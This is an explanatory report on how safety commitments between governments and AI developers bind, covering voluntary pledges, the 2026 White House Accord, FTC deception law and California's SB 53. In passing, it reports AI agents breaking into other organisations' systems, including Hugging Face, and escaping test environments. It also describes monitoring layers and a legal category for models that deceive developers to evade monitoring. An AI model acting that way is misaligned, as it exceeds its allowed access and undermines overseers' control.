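# Who can bind whom: safety commitments between governments and AI developers

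## What it takes to bind an AI developer, and who the parties are

In AI policy, a safety commitment is a promise or legal duty under which the maker of an AI system tests it for dangerous abilities, protects it from theft, reports accidents or keeps it off the market. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained public promises of this kind from seven American companies, and later from eight more. Governments have since tried agreements on testing, state and European laws, and presidential orders. All of these efforts face the problem that nobody can make a promise on behalf of the whole AI industry. Developers compete with one another and have no common body that can sign for them, and many of the people who alter and share AI models belong to no organisation.

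### Five questions to put to any commitment

A commitment is binding when an identifiable party owes it, someone has the right to enforce it, and a breach has a consequence. Five questions help to tell whether a given document meets that standard, and for how long:

1. Who owes the duty: a named company, every company above a certain size, or a vague "industry"?
2. Did the person who signed have authority to commit that party?
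3. Who can enforce the duty, and before what court or agency?
4. What does a breach cost?
5. How long does the duty last, and who can end it early?

The 2023 White House promises are a fair test case for authority, enforcement and duration. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), 15 companies made eight commitments, and the July 2023 round covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. Each company promised for itself, so authority was not a problem, but enforcement was. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that some of the promises called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Three years later, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance arrangements, still found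 no body able to impose consequences on frontier laboratories that fall short of their voluntary commitments. The companies said they intended to follow the promises until regulation on the same issues came into force, but nothing in that statement prevented a company from leaving sooner.

A breach might still have had legal consequences. BBB National Programs, in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive claims about AI without any AI-specific law. On that reasoning, a company that advertises safety testing and then skips it could face a deception case. But the enforcement actions it cites, against DoNotPay and Air AI, concerned unsubstantiated claims about AI, and applying the same reasoning to a promise about how a company will test its next model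 would go a step further.

### Who can sign for whom

Authority to bind is the legal or practical power of one person to commit another. The person who acts is the agent, and the party they act for is the principal. Authority is actual when the principal has granted it, in words or by appointing someone to a post. It is apparent when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent has it. Both kinds must rest on something the principal said or did, according to a casebook on the open textbook platform H2O, so agents cannot create their own apparent authority.

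It is fairly easy to tell whether an officer can bind a company. A board that appoints a chief executive authorises him to do whatever falls within the usual scope of the office, according to Singapore Law Watch, which cites the English case *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead*. In California, an officer's authority can come from the board, the bylaws, or the company's acquiescence when the officer used the same power before, according to a 2017 appeal decision on the legal research site Alexi. So the head of an AI company can normally sign a testing agreement for it. A promise to train no new models for a year might fall outside that authority, since it is hard to call ordinary business, and a careful government would probably ask for a board resolution. The chief executive cannot make either commitment for a rival company.

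Trade associations usually do not get round this. US labour law has tested the point because employers in one trade often bargain with a union as a group. In *Crane Sheet Metal Inc v. National Labor Relations Board* (McKay, 1982), a federal appeals court considered two contractors in southeastern Kansas that had each paid $250 to join a Kansas City employers' association. Its bylaws, which they had not seen, let it sign labour contracts for its members, and in 1977 it did so. The labour board held the two firms to the contract, although they had insisted all along on approving any contract themselves. The court refused to enforce the board's order. McKay wrote that the test is whether an employer has shown "an unequivocal intention to be bound by group action" from the outset. Membership is evidence that the association has authority to bind the employer, but it is not enough when there is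 clear evidence to the contrary.

A firm can deliberately give an association the power to bind it. AGC (2012), the trade body of American general contractors, reported on a contractor named Carr whose membership agreement barred it from withdrawing its bargaining authority in the last 90 days of a group contract. Carr tried to withdraw, but the successor contract still bound it. Winter, a federal appeals judge, found that an employer grants this authority when it joins an organisation whose principal or sole activity is negotiating such agreements for its members, provided further conditions are met. Firms outside the association are not bound in this way. In *Wagor v. Cal Kovens Construction Corporation*, an appeals court refused to let an association impose contractual duties on a competing firm that had never joined, and added that any federal policy of uniform terms for a whole industry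 must come from Congress.

The requirement of consent is general, although no court would apply these labour cases to AI mechanically. A trade group's ordinary mandate covers only advocacy, as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, shows. Its president speaks for the member companies in Washington, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and its staff opposed a Connecticut AI bill at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it. To become a counterpart, meaning a body on the developers' side with which a government can make an agreement, such a group would need each member to grant it the power to commit them.

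A legislature does not need such a grant. It can impose duties on every firm within its jurisdiction, including firms that lobbied against the law and firms that did not exist when it passed. Its authority is territorial, so California can regulate companies that do business in the state but not a laboratory that operates wholly in China.

The maintainer of an open project, who looks after a public repository of code or models, is at the other extreme. A maintainer can attach a licence, and anyone who copies the work under that licence accepts its terms by doing so, but the maintainer cannot promise a government that the copiers will behave. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and traced the family trees that link models to their descendants. One IBM language model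 had 146 descendants over five generations, many of them made by open-source developers. Across 320,065 parent-child pairs, about 15% of the children carried a different licence from the parent, and the changes tended to be from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the licence too, including its limits on use. Where a descendant's licence differed, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms. Uploaders attach these labels themselves, and some of the changes may be careless or may be lawful, but in either case a later user who relies on the label does not learn of the original conditions.

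### The instruments

Governments and developers have five main forms in which to put a commitment.

A pledge is a public voluntary commitment that states no legal penalty for breach, and its force comes from reputation and the fear of stricter measures. A contract is an agreement between identified parties that a court will enforce, and its force comes from their consent. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and its force comes from the state's power over people and firms in its jurisdiction. An executive order is a president's written direction to the executive branch, and its force comes from the powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president. A treaty is an agreement between states under international law. Its force comes from their consent, and it generally binds companies only when each state writes it into domestic law.

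| Instrument | Who owes the duty | Who can enforce it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Each company that signs | Nobody, under the pledge itself | The company's change of mind |
| Contract | The parties | Either party, in court | Its term, or its own exit clauses |
| Statute | Everyone within its definitions | Regulators, prosecutors, sometimes private plaintiffs | Repeal, a court ruling or a superior law |
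| Executive order | Federal agencies; companies only where existing law allows | The president and the agencies | A later order |
| Treaty | The states that join | Other member states, often weakly | Expiry or withdrawal |

A document's name doesn't determine which row it belongs in. Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the government asks AI companies for early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final version cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30. It is an order to the agencies but works as an invitation to the companies. Biden's 2023 order went further and required companies to share safety test results, but Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) recalled. Google, Microsoft and xAI have reached testing agreements with the Commerce Department, which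 GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes. These agreements have identifiable parties on both sides, as a contract does, but they bind like a contract only to the extent that their terms are enforceable.

### Developers, contributors and gatekeepers

Only a few companies train the most capable general-purpose models. The leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document of 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Legislative proposals instead use numerical thresholds to define which developers they cover. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26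 operations, a count of the arithmetic that goes into training. A failed Utah bill, HB 286, used the same threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Anthropic's proposal, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, would cover any developer of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly budget for AI research exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory with a huge model, a large research budget and almost no sales would therefore fall under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal but escape the main duties of Utah's bill.

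Smaller laboratories fall below the thresholds and seldom help write the rules, though the rules may affect them. In early August 2026, the White House convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss frontier rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy.

Many developers, large and small, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's help. People often call these models open source, but the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires sufficiently detailed information about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, when models that were only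 open-weight overtook open-source ones in downloads for the first time. A more important difference for who can bind whom is that an open-weight model often has a company behind it, with an address and a chief executive, while an open-source project may be no more than a repository and the people who work on it. Companies that release open-weight models include Meta and Google in the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models) in China, and Mistral and Black Forest Labs in Europe.

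Those people account for a large part of the activity. Longpre and colleagues examined downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 of models less than a year old. They attribute 33.8% to unaffiliated users and 23.8% to international or online groups, against 17.1% to Chinese developers, 15.8% to American ones, 3.6% to British ones and 1.0% to French ones. Models from companies in all countries made up 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025. Three groups that repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary machines accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. These figures stop in August 2025, and downloads are at best a proxy for use. They also give a small image tool the same weight as a model that could help someone break into a bank, so they indicate how widely development is spread but not how dangerous the models are.

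Gatekeepers are companies whose services the others need to train or share models. One is Hugging Face, which had more than two million models by 2025 but has not traditionally screened what it hosts. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) described a site where nobody reviewed a model or its contributor before the public could download the model. Chip makers and cloud providers control access to computing power, and governments already make use of that control. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 against a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A government can constrain a developer this way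 without any agreement between them, but only while the developer needs the chips or the hosting.

### A government that cannot sign for itself

The public side has no single signatory either. The Trump administration has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards. The Democrats won both houses of the next Congress in the November 2026 elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Members of both parties have bills ready, ranging from incident reporting and audits to a ban on releasing superintelligent AI. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

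US states have meanwhile passed their own laws. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists a California statute, in effect since January 2026, that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York statute that takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. The White House has opposed some state legislation. In February it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill, which then died in the Senate. A December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and the industry is pressing Congress for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 2024, with duties that phase in over several years, and other countries legislate for the firms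 within their jurisdiction.

Satisfying the president does not mean a company has satisfied California or the European Union. A president who accepts a company's pledge also cannot promise in return that Congress will leave the signatories alone.

There are six competing views on how to get commitments that hold in these conditions. Some people rely mainly on pledges by the leading companies. Others think only legislation binds. A third group prefers contracts and settlements with one developer at a time, and a fourth prefers orders under powers the executive already holds. A fifth argues that no one can sign for open-source developers, and a sixth that only agreements between states can cover everyone. Their disagreement comes down to four questions: whether pledges without penalties change what companies do, whether competitors can bind one another, whether promises outlast a change of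 strategy, owner or government, and how much activity takes place outside the companies that have signed, and at what level of capability.

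## The case for pledges made by the leading companies

The Trump administration, the companies that signed its Accord and some free-market analysts think that public promises by the leading developers are the best safety commitments a government can currently get. They argue that only a handful of firms train the most capable models, so the people who decide how to test and release those models can meet in one room. Many of them did so at the White House on 29 September 2026, and each could commit a company on the spot. On this view, it matters less that nobody can sign for the whole industry, because most of the danger comes from companies whose heads attended.

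They also argue that a pledge, unlike a statute, can keep up with the technology. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, developers know things about their models that regulators may not, and a framework that tried to prescribe every technical safeguard "could quickly become obsolete". House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

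Self-interest also gives a developer a reason to keep its promises, even where no law requires it, if customers leave developers they don't trust. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said, "Safety is how trust is earned" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump mostly talks about China. He describes AI as a race with no second place, and said on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle" the technology. Londono, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, is more measured. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the Accord as a path toward a standard of self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but lists questions that it leaves open.

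The people who hold this view don't all want the same thing from a pledge. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the Accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu thinks he regarded the job as done. The text they all signed could serve either as preparation for a law or as a substitute for one.

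### From the 2023 commitments to the Accord

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first round of White House pledges in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and the data-analysis company Palantir, joined that September. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased models from theft. They also promised to let third parties find and report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they committed to research the risks AI poses to society and to use AI to address large social problems. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help develop "the test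 by which they will be graded".

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed initially, including Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the large American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This last promise is the most demanding in any of the pledges described here, although each company set its own thresholds and so had considerable control over when the promise would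 apply.

The Accord came after a summer of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In mid-September, Amodei had called for developers to slow down until safeguards caught up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. The Accord contains nothing about pace, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. It also sets no danger thresholds and names no circumstances in which a company must stop.

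### What the signatories of the Accord agreed to

The text is one page long, plus signatures. Its core is four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of them in full.

The innermost layer is internal controls. A company should monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The signatories named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, and added that a company should ensure its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The third is an outside auditor or evaluator, which should independently assess the same controls. The last is an independent committee of the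 board, which should receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company fixes the problems they find.

Suppose a model in training tries to reach the open internet. The monitoring software that should catch the attempt belongs to the innermost layer. The internal team would check whether the software catches such attempts, and the outside auditor would test it again without relying on the team's word. If it failed, the board committee would hear about it from people other than the managers responsible. National Law Review observes that banks and listed companies also organise their audits on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls.

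What the pledges achieve depends largely on details that the signatories left out. They named no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They also did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", a gap that the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky criticised. Tom Wheeler objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to set the scope and scale of their own oversight. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of these things or had previously promised to. A sympathiser could take that as a sign that the promises are realistic, but it also means that the Accord may have changed little.

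The verbs are also weak. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government's committee on foreign investment, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken them. He found the word "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards, which carries antitrust risks of its own. But he leaves out a sentence near the end that is much closer to a promise, in which the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

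The sentence on legislation says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which commits nobody to anything. Basu thinks this preserves the possibility of a tougher federal regime. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that the signatories did not support codification now. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, is more suspicious. It argues that this sentence is what makes the accord valuable to the companies, because if Congress one day enacts the four layers, the signatories will have written the rules and complied with them in advance, while smaller developers and makers of open-weight models will have to build the whole apparatus from nothing.

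### Who signed, and what they must do by when

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company; Altman, its chief executive, spoke at its developer event that day. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended without signing. Hindustan Times lists others who did the same: Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had all made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft also run two of the largest cloud services, so the Accord includes one important gatekeeper, Nvidia, but lacks two others.

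The Accord is written for more companies than its six signatories could commit, and for the others it is only a recommendation. The signatories write that "every company" is responsible for developing its technology safely, and they intend the four layers for every company that trains or deploys frontier models. Crowell & Moring points out that few companies train such models but a great many deploy them, and it remains to be seen whether the deployers will adopt the Accord.

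There were no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. CNA (2026) reported the deadlines from a White House statement, whose wording varies from step to step.

| Step | Date | The White House's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
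| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes these deadlines as binding, but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing one. Without a consequence they are still pledges, though the dates make them easier to check, because an outsider can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. The dates also give some support to the argument about speed, since the six companies agreed to hire an auditor within about three months of signing the Accord, whereas Illinois's audit requirement starts only in 2028. The reported milestones do not specify what the auditor will be allowed to see.

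A similar pledge appeared in Britain in the same week. After King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted ten principles, and negotiations took about two months. The signatories of the Dumfries House Principles include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which had stayed out of the Accord. They pledge to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. The principles also cover the environment, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse writes that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. A private foundation wrote them and a constitutional monarch hosted the talks, so it is hard to see which public authority, if any, could require the companies to comply. The principles do show that a small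 group of companies can agree on a text quickly when someone with prestige invites them.

### How a pledge can acquire legal force

A pledge is also a public statement by a company, and several general laws attach consequences to what companies say. The most direct is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the policy statement that the FTC has followed since 1983, a deception claim has three elements:

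1. The company made a representation, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. A first case usually ends in an order to stop, and fines follow if the company breaks the order. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, though state attorneys general enforce similar laws of their own. In the opinion column *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the Accord.

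Suppose that in March 2027 one of the signatories has no external auditor, despite its promise, yet tells business customers on its website that independent auditors assess its safety controls. The FTC would have a strong case. The claim is express and false, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. A hospital choosing an AI system would reasonably believe the claim and would probably care about it.

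Without the website, the case would be much weaker. The FTC would have to rely on the Accord, and the company could argue that "believe" and "should" express only an opinion. The FTC could point to the sentence in which the companies say they are committed, and to the December deadlines, though the White House published those and the wording may not be the companies' own. Definitions would also be a problem, because a company that had paid a consultancy for a brief review could call that consultancy its independent evaluator, and no agreed method exists to prove it wrong. Materiality would be harder to show too, since few people choose a chatbot because of a page the president posted on social media. A statement about future plans does not become false merely because the plans change, so the FTC would want evidence that the company never meant to hire an auditor, or that it kept repeating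 the claim after giving up the plan.

Deception law can require a company to be honest about whether it is keeping a pledge, but it is poorly suited to making the company keep it. A company that openly announces that it is dropping the auditor has a good defence against any deception claim about its later statements.

Securities law works in a similar way for investors. Under the main federal anti-fraud rule, shareholders who sue must show a false statement of material fact, intent or recklessness, reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. "Our board committee reviews an outside audit of every frontier model" is a statement of fact that could support such a suit if it were untrue and the share price fell once the truth came out. Courts treat vague praise such as "We take safety seriously" as puffery, which cannot support a suit. When a company first offers shares to the public, it can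 be liable for a material misstatement in its registration documents even if it did not intend to mislead. This could matter for Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The same document warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and, as Duball notes, of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such warnings protect the company, because investors cannot easily complain of a risk they were told about.

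Negligence law could reach further than either of the other two kinds of claim, because a pledge might count even against a developer that never signed it. A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm. Courts consider industry practice when deciding what is reasonable, but they can require more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have brought them the weather forecast, even though most of the trade did without them. In the Accord, six leading companies state that their controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". A plaintiff harmed by a model that nobody had audited could put that sentence before a jury as evidence of what a careful developer does.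 But it would only be evidence, and the plaintiff would still have to show that an audit would have prevented the harm. A signatory that did hire an auditor could also cite the pledge in its own defence.

Nobody appears to have brought a deception claim over the Accord yet. A legal non-profit and a law firm sued OpenAI on the day of the signing, but their complaint alleges a breach of California's computer-fraud statute over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, more than two months before the Accord. Company lawyers still take the risk seriously. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This advice is some evidence that pledges have legal weight, but it is also a reason to expect vague ones, because a lawyer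 who fears a deception claim will prefer "should" to "will".

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC is investigating several of the companies that signed, but the public reports don't show that it has begun to enforce their pledges. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the formal investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. It reportedly concerns the safety controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes it as an inquiry into possibly unfair or deceptive practices and predicts that it will compel testimony and documents. None of these accounts names the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments or the Accord as the basis for the investigation.

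The Accord could not have prompted the FTC's inquiry. News of the inquiry broke on 30 September, the day after the signing, but according to AI Central it had already been under way for weeks. An older promise could still come up, since a deception inquiry can cover anything a company has told the public about safety. For now, the investigation is evidence only that the FTC will look into these companies under general consumer law.

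The record of the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, makes it uncertain how far he would go. He dissented from the agency's 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, and the agency later set the order aside under his leadership. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the FTC to review past investigations so that they did not "unduly burden AI innovation", according to DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. DiResta adds that the agency still pursues companies for deceptive claims about what their AI products can do. A case about a false audit claim would fit that narrower policy better than a case alleging that a company's safety work was inadequate.

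### The answer to "no penalty and no enforcer"

Critics of the Accord repeatedly object that it lacks sanctions. It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), and no federal agency is responsible for supervising compliance. Trump's description of the Accord as "morally binding" did not answer this objection. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

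The administration replies that other laws already contain the penalties. Sacks said the law would punish companies that neglected safety, and Trump told reporters that when people misuse these models, "I believe we are going to nab them." Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would do this. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. Ferguson has also said the government will strictly enforce existing law. The task force that Trump announced on 4 October, with Ferguson among its leaders, is considering how liability laws apply to AI companies.

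This reply is more convincing about harm than about neglected precautions. A statute against computer intrusion can punish a company whose agents break into a hospital's records, if prosecutors can get around the requirement in such laws that somebody intended the access. It does not apply to a company that skips its audit but happens to cause no harm. The four layers are meant to catch problems before anyone is hurt, but most of the laws the administration has in mind apply only afterwards.

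Supporters can argue more convincingly that the companies are under pressure to keep the pledge. The task force has met them and set dates, so someone in government is at least tracking progress. The signatories also know from the sentence on codification that their promises could become law, and the November elections made that threat more credible by giving control of Congress to a party that wants to regulate. But as long as the president opposes new restrictions, a signatory that misses the January deadline has less to fear from Congress. The White House would also have to decide whether to publicly criticise a company whose cooperation it has been celebrating.

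## The case that only legislation binds

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union think a developer's safety duties should not depend on its consent. Unlike a pledge, a statute applies to companies that refuse to sign, and a public official can enforce it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature accepted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. But it found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so it made the reporting mandatory.

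Some developers also want mandatory rules. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, arguing that the law would formalise what leading companies already did and that without it they might have reason to put growth ahead of safety. Amodei had made a similar argument in the New York Times that year, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had voluntary disclosure policies, but that their incentives might change as models became more powerful. If he is right, there is reason to legislate even while companies are keeping their pledges.

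OpenAI at first lobbied against SB 53, as did Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the trade group TechNet (The San Francisco Standard, *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI*, 2025). In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by making companies monitor their models for such incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

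### How SB 53 makes a company keep its own rules

SB 53 lets developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks, but requires them to follow what they write.

1. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.
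2. A large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.
3. The company must comply with its framework. If it doesn't, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.
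4. The company may change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

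Suppose a company's framework says that outside experts will test any model with dangerous hacking abilities before release, and the company then releases such a model untested. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty, which nobody could do under a pledge. But the company could have deleted that commitment a week before the release and would have had 30 days to explain why. SB 53 holds a company to whatever its framework currently promises, and it lists the topics the framework must cover but sets no minimum level of protection.

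SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Unlike the FTC's deception standard, it does not require that a statement bear on what consumers buy or do. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. These reports matter because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and outsiders rarely see whether a company has followed its internal procedures.

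The rules on reporting accidents are narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An incident counts if it involves death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into the last category. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to an earlier version of the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

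The penalty clause also has a gap. A company that trains a very large model but earns less than $500 million must still report incidents and publish basic information about its models. But the clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general cannot use it against such a company.

### Alleged violations and a lawsuit under older laws

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long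 periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

A court hearing the case would have to interpret a document that the defendant wrote for itself. In contract disputes, judges often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't say whether they should do so here. If they don't, a company has a reason to word its document vaguely.

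In September the Midas Project made a simpler allegation, that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relayed a report in Fortune. The tiers come from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's rules (OpenAI, 2026). They cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI replied that it complied with the law and had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objects that the older document contains no separate assessment of loss of control. This dispute would be easier for a court to settle, because anyone can check whether a tier appears in a published report. The harder question would be whether the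 framework obliged OpenAI to publish the tiers or only to assign them.

No penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 has become public for any of these releases. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

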